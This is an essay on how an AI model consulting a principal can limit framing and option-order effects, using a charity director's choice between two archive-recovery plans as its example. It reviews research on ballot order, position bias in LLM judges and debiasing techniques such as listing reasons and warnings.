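They pair each set of options *X* with an "ancillary condition" *d*, a feature of the situation that can affect the choice but has no bearing on how good the outcome is. If *C*(*X*, *d*) is what the person would choose from *X* under condition *d*, then

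*x P\* y* if and only if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any *X* containing both *x* and *y*, and any *d*.

*x* counts as better than *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. With two plans, Plan A counts as better for the director only if she picks it under both descriptions.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating ancillary conditions from real features of the options by imagining that someone else chooses for the person. If a planner must give her a red car or a green one, he can sensibly ask which she would choose, because the colour is the same whoever chooses. Conditions that belong to the act of choosing, such as its timing, don't carry over to the planner's choice. By this test, the wording of the AI's message is an ancillary condition, because it makes no difference to the records once somebody has picked a plan.

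The rule can't produce a cycle, so nobody can lead the director through a series of supposed improvements that ends where she started. It also never overrules a choice, because any plan she picks under at least one description remains acceptable. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs of options. However, if she picks a different plan under each description, both remain acceptable and the rule doesn't choose between them.

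The difference between the two answers can be harmless when they are amounts. Suppose the director would pay a recovery firm up to £4,000 after reading what it would save, and up to £6,000 after reading what the charity would otherwise lose. If the firm quotes £3,500, she would hire it under either description, and if it quotes £7,000, she would refuse under either. The AI lacks an answer only if the quote falls between her two limits.

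Bernheim and Rangel also let an analyst exclude some choices, such as those a person makes when confused or manipulated. This would help when a principal misreads the figures, as many of Macchi and Zulato's participants did. But an AI that can discard an answer after seeing it can discard whichever one it dislikes. Bernheim and Rangel want exclusions to be explicit and, where possible, based on objective criteria. For an AI, that would mean choosing the test before it asks. For example, it could discard an answer only if the principal gets a factual question about the options wrong.

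### What the rule can miss

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, independently describe a similar ranking, in which *x* is above *y* if the person picks *x* from the pair under every frame, but they are more doubtful about what such a ranking means. In one of their examples, a person considers options in the order she notices them, stops when she runs out of time, and picks the best of those she has considered. She takes the most noticeable option if she has time for only one, and the one she prefers if she has time for two.

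The director might approve Plan A on a busy day, after reading only about that plan, and pick Plan B on a quiet day, after reading about both. The rule leaves the matter unresolved because the ranking gives her attention and her preference the same weight. Anyone who knew how she reached each answer would trust the one from the quiet day.

Another of their examples is a person who accepts the first option that is good enough. If her choice changes with the order of the list, she may seem not to care which of two acceptable options she gets. But she could still value one more, and would then be better off if it came first.

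Salant and Rubinstein also consider someone whose choice depends on how heavily each option is advertised. If enough advertising can make her choose any option, each is chosen under some frame, so none ranks above another, even though she values them differently. Testing more frames can remove rankings but never create them, so an AI that keeps trying new wordings will probably find one that overturns a sound preference. Using two fair descriptions is a better test than searching for any wording that makes the principal switch. If she switches, the AI should find out how the wording affected her.

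### Estimating what a group prefers

When the principal is a body with many members, the AI needn't ask anyone twice. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, show how to estimate the preferences of people who would answer consistently, even if each person sees only one frame. The estimate needs four assumptions:

- The frame doesn't change which option is best for anyone.
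- Chance decides who sees which frame.
- People who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

In the disease problem, 72 per cent chose the sure option in the gain frame and 22 per cent chose it in the loss frame. If nobody would switch from the gamble in the gain frame to the sure option in the loss frame, each person would either choose the sure option in both frames, choose the gamble in both, or choose the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame.

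| | Gain frame | Loss frame | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the sure option | Sure | Sure | 22% |
| Always choose the gamble | Gamble | Gamble | 28% |
| Follow the frame | Sure | Gamble | 50% |

The shares come from people who resisted the frame they saw. Anyone who took the sure option in the loss frame would also have taken it in the gain frame, which gives 22 per cent. Anyone who gambled in the gain frame would also have gambled in the loss frame, which gives 28 per cent. The remaining 50 per cent follow the frame. So half the people are consistent, and of those, 22/(22 + 28) = 44 per cent prefer the sure option. In general, if *Y*₁ is the share choosing an option in the frame that favours it and *Y*₀ the share choosing it in the other frame, the estimate is

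*Y*₀ / (*Y*₀ + 1 − *Y*₁).

With about 150 people per group, the 44 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the consistent half could easily be split evenly.

The assumption that nobody goes against the frame is the easiest to doubt. A reader who sees "200 people will be saved" might suspect a sales pitch and so choose the gamble. Suppose a share *b* of people would gamble in the gain frame and take the sure option in the loss frame. The calculation then overstates the consistent share for each option by *b*, which pulls the estimate towards 50 per cent. The correct figure is (22 − *b*)/(50 − 2*b*), with *b* in percentage points. If *b* is 10, it falls from 44 to 40 per cent, and if *b* is 22, it falls to zero. Apart from sampling error, 44 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the consistent group's support for the sure option.

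We still don't know what the other half prefer. If all of them really prefer the gamble, 22 per cent of the whole population prefer the sure option, and if all of them prefer the sure option, 72 per cent do. Those limits are the two original results. If some people may react to the wording in the opposite way to most, the share who prefer the sure option could be anywhere from zero to 94 per cent.

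We can apply the 44 per cent to everyone only if people's preferences are unrelated to whether they follow the frame, and Goldin and Reck expect the two to be related in many cases. For example, people with a lot at stake may choose more carefully and may also tend to favour one option. In data on a workplace pension, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the enrolment default were also more likely to prefer enrolling, so judging everyone by the consistent employees would have understated support for the pension. Some philosophers and psychologists would say that people who follow the frame have no settled preference. If so, the consistent group's preferences are the only ones to estimate.

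The difference could change the result of a vote. Suppose a proposal needs support from two-thirds of a charity's members. Half read a gain frame and 75 per cent of them support it, while the other half read a loss frame and 55 per cent support it. Total support is 65 per cent, so the proposal fails. But under the four assumptions, 80 per cent of members are consistent, and 55/80, or about 69 per cent, of those are in favour. As Goldin and Reck point out, splitting voters evenly between two wordings pulls the total towards 50 per cent. The AI should give the charity the total, the estimate for consistent members and the result under each wording. It shouldn't declare the proposal passed, because it can't identify the members who followed the frame and has no authority to ignore their votes.

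### One principal and four possible pairs of answers

A single director gives the AI two answers, so there are four possible combinations. In the archive problem, the gain frame should push her towards Plan A, the sure option, and the loss frame towards Plan B, the gamble.

| Gain frame | Loss frame | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | She prefers A | Carry out A |
| B | B | She prefers B | Carry out B |
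| A | B | She followed the wording | Treat the choice as open |
| B | A | She misread, distrusted the wording or changed her mind | Check the facts with her, then treat the choice as open |

Matching answers are better evidence when her first answer went against the frame. Suppose the AI begins with the loss frame, which favours Plan B. If she chooses Plan A, the frame's influence can't explain her choice. If she chooses Plan B and then repeats it in the gain frame, the first message may explain both answers. By Goldin and Reck's reasoning, an answer against the frame makes the second question unnecessary, because a person who chooses an option after an unfavourable description would also choose it after a favourable one. The AI could then ask again only when her answer agrees with the frame. This saves time, but the AI has to know which option its wording favours, and that is hard to predict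 in cases like the lung cancer question.

Two consistent answers can still be mistaken. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who are too impatient by their own long-term standards. Changing the default doesn't expose this, because they make the same impatient choice under either default. Similarly, if both of the AI's messages overstate the odds of a full repair, that error may lead the director to choose the gamble both times.

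When the answers differ, the wording may not be the cause. The director may find the plans so evenly matched that she would have switched even if the AI had repeated its first message word for word. With one person and one decision, the AI can't distinguish this from a framing effect, so it shouldn't tell her that the wording swayed her. It can show her both answers, explain that both descriptions gave the same facts, and then take one of several next steps.

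**The AI can ask for her reasons.** This is the best way to discover a misunderstanding. The director might say that she chose Plan A because she thought the other 6,000 records had a backup, and the AI can correct that and ask again. Reasons are less useful when she has understood everything. In their other study, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 365 Princeton students one version each of up to seven framing problems and asked half of them to explain their choices briefly. All seven problems produced framing effects, and giving reasons did not reduce them. Each student saw only one version of a problem, so asking someone to explain a conflict she can see might still help. But the director may produce a good reason for whichever answer she gave last, and the AI would be making the decision for her if it judged which of her reasons was better.

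**The AI might choose the reversible option.** If it can switch off the array safely and get a specialist's opinion, it might keep both plans available while the director thinks. This limits the damage from acting on the wrong answer. Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't support this, though, because the director never compared waiting with either plan. During the delay, researchers can't use the archive and the disks may deteriorate. An AI that always falls back on the reversible option will also favour delay and the status quo whenever its principal is undecided, which is another way of steering her. It should do this only if she has authorised it, and should tell her the drawbacks of the delay and when it has to end.

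**The AI could report the matter as unresolved.** This is the most accurate response, and the closest to Bernheim and Rangel's approach of accepting the remaining ambiguity. The AI would tell the director that she chose Plan A when it described the records saved and Plan B when it described the records lost, and that it won't treat either as her decision. But she still has to decide, with the same information as before. If she doesn't, the array will fail and the charity will lose all 9,000 records, an outcome she didn't choose under either description. The report therefore needs to give a deadline and state clearly what will happen if she misses it.

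## Does randomising the order of options help?

Even if the AI describes two plans evenly, it has to put one of them first. If it always starts with the plan it prefers, some principals will choose that plan because of its position. Randomising the order is easy and gives the principal nothing extra to read. It stops the AI from using the order to favour its preferred plan, but the order can still determine what a particular principal chooses.

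Position matters partly because people often settle for the first option that seems good enough, and tend to look for reasons in favour of whatever they are considering. Readers usually start at the top of a list, so both habits help the first option. Listeners have little time to think about the first option before hearing the next, and the last option is freshest in their minds when the list ends. The order therefore tends to favour the first plan in a written message and the last plan a voice assistant reads out.

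### How large position effects are

*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) combined 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. In each, interviewers read two possible answers in one order to about half the respondents and in the reverse order to the rest. On average, an answer gained 2.19 percentage points from being read second. The advantage was larger when the question was hard to understand and when the answers were full sentences instead of single words. It averaged 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.57 among those with some college education.

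The best evidence on how order affects readers comes from California, which draws the letters of the alphabet at random before each election and lists local candidates' surnames in that order. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) found that in 29,076 local elections, being first on the ballot added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the probability of winning. *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government* (Firoozi and Carney, 2025) put the average gain in vote share at 1.51 points, but the gain was close to zero for mayors and as high as 4 points for little-known offices such as public finance officer. The charity's director knows little about the two archive plans beyond what the AI tells her, so she is more like a voter choosing a finance officer than one choosing a mayor.

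Voters settling for the first acceptable candidate can't fully explain ballot order effects. When a race fills several seats, voters who choose this way still have a vote left when they reach the second name, so the first two candidates should do equally well. But Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, found that second-listed candidates were about seven percentage points less likely to win than first-listed ones.

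### What a random order changes

Suppose an AI asks its principals to make 1,000 choices between two equally popular options, and in 16 per cent of them the principal picks an option only because it comes first. The other 840 decisions split evenly, 420 to each option.

| | AI's preferred option | Other option | Decisions settled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred option always first | 580 | 420 | 160 |
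| Random order each time | 500 on average | 500 on average | 160 |

Randomising the order removes the AI's advantage of 80 decisions because position no longer consistently favours one side. But position affects each decision as strongly as before, and still determines 160 of them, or 16 per cent. That share is high compared with the human evidence. By the same calculation, about 2 per cent of answers in the telephone surveys depended on the order. The order also determined about 6 per cent of the results in California's two-candidate races, where Meredith and Salant found that the first-listed candidate won 53.1 per cent of the time.

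A random order doesn't necessarily reduce the number of mistakes either. If the people who made those 160 decisions would otherwise have split evenly between the options, about 80 of them end up with an option they would have rejected, whether the order is fixed or random. If 70 per cent would have preferred Option A, always listing A first produces 48 mistakes, always listing B first produces 112, and a random order produces 80 on average. An AI that knows what most people want could do better than chance by putting the popular option first. But its principals would have to trust it to rank the options in their interests, and randomising is meant to avoid relying on that trust.

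### Where randomising is useful

Randomising works well for routine consultations, because the effects of position tend to cancel out over many decisions. In the example, with random ordering, the human would choose the AI's preferred option in between about 488 and 512 decisions 95 per cent of the time. This is reassuring if the decisions matter about equally, but if one matters more than all the rest together, the total is a poor measure of the harm.

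Randomising also takes control of the order away from whoever asks the question. According to MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, local rules in the United States may give first place on the ballot to the incumbent, the party that won the last vote for governor or the first person to file the paperwork. Firoozi and Carney explain that California adopted a lottery for ballot order after the state's Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that listing incumbents first or candidates alphabetically gave some of them a systematic advantage. Officials hold the draw after the deadline for entering the race, so nobody can use the result to decide whether to stand.

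An AI needs similar safeguards. It should finish writing the options before their order is drawn at random, and software outside its control should make the draw once and record the result. Otherwise, the AI could keep drawing until it got the order it wanted, or improve the description of whichever option came second. When a question frames an outcome as both a gain and a loss, the same draw can decide which framing comes first.

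A random order does much less for a single irreversible decision. In a Californian local race, every voter sees the same randomly drawn order, so one draw affects the whole result. Meredith and Salant examined 7,846 such races and found that first-listed candidates won 55.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if order had no effect. They therefore won about one in ten of the races they would otherwise have lost. The lottery gives every candidate the same chance of being listed first, but the order can still change who wins.

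The director's case is like the town's, because the storage array fails only once. With a random order, the AI can't use position to steer her towards Plan A, but Plan A can still land in the favoured position by chance. Short, simple descriptions will help her more, because they make position less influential, and so will a check on whether the order affected her answer.

### Splitting the orders between people, or asking one person twice

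Counterbalancing across people means giving each order to an equal share of them. California does something close to this for state and federal offices by rotating the order across districts, so that no candidate is listed first everywhere. If the charity's ten trustees are voting on the archive, the AI can list Plan A first for five of them and Plan B first for the other five. Tossing a coin for each trustee would be worse, because about a third of the time it would give one order to at least seven of the ten.

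Showing each order to half the members pulls the result towards 50 per cent, as using two wordings does. If 70 per cent of a large membership would choose Plan A on its merits, but 16 per cent of members choose by order alone, Plan A gets 66.8 per cent on average. Goldin and Reck's estimate would recover the 70 per cent, but its assumptions are as open to doubt for order as for wording.

Counterbalancing within one person means asking them the same question twice, with the options in a different order each time. This can reveal that a particular principal's answer is unstable, which giving each person only one order can't do. But it has the same weakness as reframing, since a principal who remembers their first answer may repeat it.

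If two people have to approve the decision, the AI can show them the options in opposite orders and ask them to answer separately. Suppose the director and the chair of trustees both choose Plan A. Its position can't be the reason for both choices, because it came first for only one of them. If they disagree, the order may have influenced them or they may want different things, and they will have to discuss it.

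### What order-swapping shows in model judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers to a question is better. Many run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. A model that handles each request separately has no record of its first verdict, so the swap tests the effect of order more cleanly than it would with a person. The results concern models, but they show that the average bias can be small even when many individual decisions change with the order.

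Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers shown in both orders. They measured net position bias, which is how far the first answer's share of wins departs from one half. For 17 of the judges, they also counted how often swapping the answers changed the verdict. On average, swapping changed 9.9 per cent of verdicts on MT-Bench, which asks for a preference between answers, and 17.3 per cent on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively better.

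| Judge | Net position bias (MT-Bench) | Verdicts changed (MT-Bench) | Verdicts changed (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini barely favoured either position overall, but about one in seven of its verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. Some of those changes were noise, because its verdicts also varied when Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparison. They turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the figures may differ in ordinary use.

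The direction of the bias isn't predictable enough for a standard correction. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested AI judges on summaries of news articles, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second in 273 comparisons and whichever came first in 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a much smaller test with 29 questions, the same model mostly chose the first answer. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position matters most when the two answers are close in quality. If the same is true of people, order will most often decide choices where picking the wrong option matters least, although two plans can be similar in overall quality and still differ greatly in what they put at risk.

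With enough swapped comparisons, researchers can estimate a judge's position bias and remove it from the results. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, do this with a model in which the log-odds that a judge prefers answer *i* to answer *j* are

*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *b* if *i* comes first, and *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − *b* if it comes second.

Here *s* is the judge's underlying score for an answer and *b* is the strength of its preference for the first position. If *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ and *b* are both 1, the judge picks *i* 88 per cent of the time when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second. The average is 69 per cent, compared with 73 per cent if there were no position bias. As with the charity's members, averaging over the two orders stops position from favouring either option but makes the preference between them look weaker than it is.

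Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 models. When they swapped only 5 per cent of the comparisons, rankings that ignored order predicted human preferences markedly worse, while those that estimated *b* stayed stable. Estimating *b* takes many answers from the same person, so an AI can't do it for a director who makes one decision.

Removing position bias doesn't guarantee better judgments. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six models choose a score from a list and varied the order of the scores. Averaging over ten balanced orders significantly improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 tests, compared with repeating one fixed order. The improvement was mainly in models with a strong position bias. Models that benefited got about two-thirds of the improvement from the first three orders, so a few orders are usually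 enough.

### When the order carries meaning

A person would probably find a scale that runs 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 confusing, though a model can process it. Holbrook and colleagues recommend routinely rotating answers, but their experiments covered only answers with no natural order. When options run from mild to severe or from cheap to expensive, the sequence helps the reader compare them. *Risky business*, a review, describes a decision aid for treating acute stroke. Some patients preferred it to show the possible outcomes in the order independence, dependence and death. An AI can keep such a sequence intact and randomise only its direction, so that half of the principals read from best to worst and half from worst to best. This may still be unkind to frightened patients who would rather not read about death first.

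Events should stay in the order they happen. If a repair involves copying the disks, replacing the controller and then restoring the files, shuffling those steps makes the plan harder to follow. The AI can still randomise whether the whole repair plan comes before or after the alternative.

Questions also need a fixed order when one depends on the answer to another. The director can't sensibly say how much to pay a recovery firm before she has decided whether to hire one. When neither question depends on the other, the AI can randomise their order, but if the first answer might influence the second, she should see both questions before answering either.

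Shuffling can also disrupt a habit. Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes*, consider elections where some contests show the candidates' parties and others don't. Voters who assume that the parties appear in the same order throughout will vote against their intentions when the order changes. Similarly, if the AI has listed the cheaper supplier first every week for a year, the director may have got used to replying "the first one". Before it starts shuffling, the AI should tell her that the order will vary, give each option a fixed name, and ask her to answer by name.

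## Does it help to warn principals or have them list reasons on both sides?

The remedies so far change what the AI writes, the order it uses or how often it asks. Other techniques require more of the reader. The AI can warn her about framing, tell her to think hard, or have her write down reasons before she chooses. The evidence is best for telling people which option to argue for first, while general encouragement to think has been much less successful.

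### Why the first reasons count most

According to query theory, collecting reasons for one option makes reasons for the other harder to recall, so people tend to find more reasons for the option they consider first, and tend to choose it. The frame influences which option they start with. Describing the sure option as "200 people will be saved" makes it attractive, so people start with reasons for it, while "400 people will die" makes it repellent, so they start with reasons for the gamble.

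Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, tested this with a version of the disease problem in which 720 lives were at stake. In their first study, 170 online participants typed their thoughts one at a time, made a choice, and then sorted the thoughts into advantages and disadvantages of each programme. The researchers scored the order of each person's reasons as

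2(*R*gamble − *R*sure)/*n*,

where *R* is the median position in the list of the reasons favouring an option and *n* is the number of relevant reasons. If someone gives two reasons for the sure option and then two for the gamble, the median positions are 1.5 and 3.5, and the score is 1. The opposite order scores −1.

The average score was 0.40 in the gain frame and 0.14 in the loss frame, a difference just short of significance (*p* = 0.052). Reasons for the sure option outnumbered reasons for the gamble by 1.18 on average in the gain frame and by 0.41 in the loss frame. People who listed more reasons for an option, and listed them earlier, were also more likely to choose it. But they sorted their thoughts after choosing, so someone who had just picked the sure option may have read an ambiguous thought as support for it. A better test is to control the order in which people argue.

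### Starting with the option the frame disfavours

Wall and colleagues did this in their second study. They recruited 584 people and kept the 534 who passed an attention check. Some had to write reasons for the sure option before reasons for the gamble, and others did the reverse. Overall, 71.4 per cent chose the sure option in the gain frame and 42.6 per cent in the loss frame.

The frame mattered much more when people began with the option it favoured. Its coefficient, which is the difference between the two frames in the log-odds of choosing the sure option, was 1.76 in that order and 0.70 in the opposite order. The odds of choosing the sure option were therefore almost six times as high in the gain frame as in the loss frame with the first order, and twice as high with the second. A later study with 576 participants used a more vivid problem, in which Ebola threatened children and a photograph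 accompanied each frame. The coefficient was 1.65 with the first order and 0.61 with the second. The framing effect remained significant in both studies, as Wall and colleagues had predicted, because people find it hard to suppress the starting point that the frame suggests.

The coefficients and the overall percentages from the second study together imply roughly these shares choosing the sure option:

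| | Argued for the sure option first | Argued for the gamble first |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | 77% | 66% |
| Loss frame | 49% | 36% |

When people argued first for the option the frame favoured, 77% chose the sure option in one frame and 36% in the other, a gap of about 41 points. When they argued first for the other option, the gap was about 17 points (66% and 49%). But in both frames, arguing for the sure option first made people 11 to 13 points more likely to choose it. The technique therefore reduces the framing effect by adding an order effect that pushes the opposite way.

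Telling the principal to begin with reasons for Plan B has limited use, because it will push her towards Plan B if the message is already balanced. An AI could give that instruction to steer her towards Plan B while presenting it as a safeguard.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because everyone in the second study had to follow one of the two orders. The fairest available comparison is with the studies in which people listed their thoughts in any order. For the plain disease problem, the frame's coefficient was 0.69 in those studies, compared with 0.70 for people who began with the disfavoured option. For the vivid version, it was 1.25, compared with 0.61. These comparisons are between separate experiments, so chance could explain much of the difference. None of the four studies had a group that chose without listing anything, so they can't show whether listing reasons is better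 than an ordinary question.

For a question designer, the procedure would be to work out which option the wording favours, ask for reasons for the other option, then ask for reasons for the favoured one, and only then ask for the choice. If the archive message mentioned only the 3,000 records that Plan A saves, the AI would add:

> Before you choose, please write down any reasons for preferring Plan B. Then write down any reasons for preferring Plan A.

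An AI that knows its message is slanted should usually rewrite it instead. The procedure is more useful when the AI must pass on someone else's words unchanged, such as a supplier's offer that mentions only success rates.

### Listing advantages and disadvantages

A simpler exercise is to ask people to list the good and bad points of every option, without trying to counter the frame's order. Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* with 102 undergraduates, who read three descriptions of medical treatments. The control group showed a framing effect in two of the three cases. Students who listed advantages and disadvantages before choosing showed no framing effect in those two cases.

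The 102 students were split across two frames and two conditions, so each group had only about 25. If listing reasons had cut the framing gap from 40 points to 20, a test with groups this small would have failed to detect the remaining effect about 70 per cent of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that listing reasons removes the framing effect, though listing may well reduce it.

Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, ran a similar experiment with 63 students and 61 older adults with an average age of 77. They chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer after reading either survival or mortality figures. Half then listed advantages and disadvantages of both treatments, while the others answered questions about stress, dental care or fitness, which took comparable time and effort. Everyone saw the figures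 in three formats. The table gives the percentage who chose surgery in the survival frame minus the percentage who chose it in the mortality frame.

| Group and format | Without listing | With listing |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, running totals | 37.5 | 22.0 |
| Younger, separate periods | 37.5 | 16.7 |
| Younger, life expectancy | 6.2 | 17.5 |
| Older, running totals | −0.5 | 44.7 |
| Older, separate periods | 42.8 | 40.1 |
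| Older, life expectancy | 23.3 | 17.1 |

Woodhead counts the exercise as a success for the younger adults because, in two formats, their framing effect was significant without it and not significant with it. But a gap of 22 points remained in the first format, about what one would expect from a question asked without any safeguard. The 15.5-point reduction has a margin of error of about 47 points, because each figure in the table comes from only 27 to 32 people.

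In the first format, older adults showed no framing effect without listing reasons and a large one with it. That increase also has a margin of error of nearly 50 points, so it doesn't show that listing does harm. Averaged over all six rows, the gap was 24.5 points without listing and 26.4 with it. If listing reliably helps, this experiment was too small to detect it.

Woodhead noticed that many of the older participants wrote about friends and relatives, such as a neighbour who had found radiation painful, instead of the figures in front of them. Such reasons may be worth considering, but they don't help the reader convert survival figures into mortality figures. Both experiments measured choices made soon after the exercise, so they don't show whether the exercise would help with a question the following week.

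### Warnings

A warning takes the least effort of these techniques. The AI could add a sentence telling the director that its wording may influence the answer and asking them to consider the facts carefully. In *Impact of Warning Messages on the Reliance Level on Decision Aids*, Septiari and Goedono (2020) tested warnings in a similar setting. Their 78 participants, mostly undergraduates, played an accountant deciding whether to follow a computerised aid's recommendation. Some read a favourable description of the aid's reliability and others an unfavourable one, with no warning, a weak warning or a strong one. Without a warning, people relied on the aid more after the favourable description. Septiari and Goedono report that both warnings reduced this difference.

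There were six groups, so each had about 13 people. A change in the framing effect between two conditions would have a margin of error of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is larger than most framing effects. The result needs a much bigger replication before AI designers rely on it.

Septiari and Goedono report that an earlier experiment on internet shopping, by Cheng and Wu in 2010, found a strong warning more effective than a weak one. They also cite experiments in which warnings reduced anchoring (the pull of a first number on later estimates) and hindsight bias, but didn't eliminate them. Woodhead describes a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff in which a warning didn't reduce hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave people difficult questions with the correct answers circled and asked them to respond as if they hadn't seen the answers. One group also read an explanation of hindsight bias and a request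 to avoid it, but both groups overestimated how much they would have known.

A warning might fail because the director learns from it that her judgment may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. She might ignore it, or distrust the option the message seems to promote and overcorrect. A warning that includes the missing fact ("Plan A also loses 6,000 records") avoids this problem, but any improvement then comes from the fact rather than the warning.

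A warning may also be meant to make people take the decision more seriously, but this can strengthen the framing effect. *The reversing influence of involvement on the framing effect* reports two studies in which greater involvement enlarged the effect when the outcomes were emotional, as in the disease problem, and reduced it when choices were based on more rational considerations. In a shopping experiment with 238 participants, *Involvement moderates the effect of message framing on consumers' perceived monetary gain* found that the frame changed how much money highly involved people thought they would gain by buying the cheaper product, but had no such effect on less involved people. Telling the director how much depends on her answer could therefore make her more susceptible to the wording.

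### Considering the opposite

Asking people to consider the opposite is more specific than warning them, because it tells them to look for reasons their first answer might be wrong. Arkes and colleagues tested a version of this against hindsight bias in a 1988 study, which Woodhead reviews. Neuropsychologists read a short case history with three possible diagnoses. Those who knew the correct diagnosis overestimated the probability they would have given it beforehand. The bias disappeared in a group who also knew the correct diagnosis but first had to write one reason for each of the three.

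Fischhoff's participants knew about the bias and still showed it, whereas these neuropsychologists had to think of the other possibilities. That contrast fits query theory, but it concerns memory for one's own judgment. The closest test for framing is by Wall and colleagues, where the effect was smaller, but never zero, when people first argued for the disfavoured option. All these reasons came from the person deciding, and someone else's might work differently.

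### Asking for a justification

An AI could also ask the principal to explain her choice, but this did not reduce framing effects in LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment. Their students gave their rationale together with their choice, so some may have chosen first and explained afterwards. Earlier experiments don't show that writing before choosing reliably prevents framing effects. In an experiment by Sieck and Yates, writing beforehand reduced the effect in the disease problem, but LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that participants had to spend 50 minutes thinking about it. Woodhead adds that writing beforehand failed with a problem about a scholarship, and that telling people they would have to explain themselves later didn't remove the effect in the disease problem. Miller and Fagley found framing effects only among participants who gave no rationale, but LeBoeuf and Shafir note that even in that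 group, Miller and Fagley failed to reproduce several familiar framing effects.

Researchers disagree partly because they define success differently. In a 1993 experiment by Takemura, people who justified their answers took the gamble 54 per cent of the time in the gain frame and 81 per cent in the loss frame. Takemura didn't count this as a framing effect because the majority preferred the gamble in both frames. LeBoeuf and Shafir rightly object that the change of 27 percentage points is what matters.

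### Calculating, and thinking like a scientist

Thomas and Millar (2011), in *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults*, got much better results with gambles for imaginary money. In a typical question, people started with $150 and chose between a sure gain of $270 and a 90 per cent chance of gaining $300. Other questions described losses from a larger starting sum, and everyone answered both kinds.

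In the first experiment, 240 people did a short task after every four choices. Some multiplied amounts by percentages, using numbers like those in the gambles, and others recalled the starting sums. In the second experiment, 272 people received one instruction at the start, either to think like a scientist, using logic and critical thinking, or to think like a gambler, following their gut feelings. The table shows how many percentage points more often people took the risky option in the loss frame than in the gain frame.

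| Task or instruction | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Recall starting sums | 10 | 30 |
| Multiply amounts by percentages | 2 | 3 |
| Think like a gambler | 9 | 14 |
| Think like a scientist | 0 | −1 |

The scientific instruction kept working over 48 choices in one session. At an average of 22 seconds each, the choices took a little under 18 minutes. People given this instruction took only about five seconds longer per choice than those who followed their gut feelings.

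Neither experiment had a group that simply answered the questions. Trying to remember numbers may have distracted people from the gambles, as Thomas and Millar acknowledge, and advice to follow gut feelings may have made the framing effect larger than usual. If an ordinary question would have produced a gap of, say, eight points, the difference between 14 points and −1 overstates the benefit.

The gambles were also unusually well suited to calculation, because both options in every pair had the same expected value. Someone who works this out sees that the frame gives her no reason to prefer either option, and may then choose more or less at random. In the two groups encouraged to calculate or reason, people chose the risky option between 43 and 48 per cent of the time in both frames. The archive plans also have the same expected value, so the director can't decide how much risk the charity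 should take just by calculating it.

### Training in statistics

A statistics course might give lasting protection against framing effects if they come partly from trouble with numbers. In *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, Borracci, Arribalzaga and Thierer (2020) gave 79 medical students and 93 hospital residents in Argentina the same questionnaire before and after a compulsory course. The students' course lasted a semester and the residents' two months. Both covered probability, sampling and effect size, and neither referred to the questionnaire.

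The results were mixed. In a risky-choice question, the students' odds ratio (1 means no framing effect) fell from 1.84 before the course to 0.85 after it. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.93 to 3.65 and 0.44 to 1.63. The residents' ratio hardly changed (1.67 before and 1.64 after). Their goal framing effect disappeared, but their attribute framing effect grew. Several other questions measured something other than framing as defined here, such as whether people realise that small samples vary more than large ones.

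There was no group without training, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions before. The answers were also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't compare each person's two sets. Borracci and colleagues tested people again after the course, the longest interval in any of these studies, but they report no later follow-up. Statistics courses have other benefits and may help a principal avoid mistakes such as adding up running totals, but an AI can't assume that a trained principal is unaffected by its wording.

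### When thinking starts from the frame

These mixed results make sense if thinking harder doesn't change where a person starts. Suppose the director reads only that Plan A saves 3,000 records. She thinks of the researchers who need them and the grant that paid for the scanning. With another ten minutes, she may think of two more reasons to protect those records and still not consider the 6,000 that would be lost under Plan A. If the AI then asks for a justification, she has a good one ready, and the extra time has made her more confident in an answer that the wording suggested.

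An exploratory analysis by Wall and colleagues supports this account. They used software to score the emotional tone of what people wrote. In the studies that didn't prescribe an order of arguing, people who read the gain frame wrote more positively about the sure option, relative to the gamble, than people who read the loss frame. In the studies that did prescribe an order, changing it had no significant effect on tone. People can apparently follow an instruction to start with the other option and still describe both options in the frame's terms.

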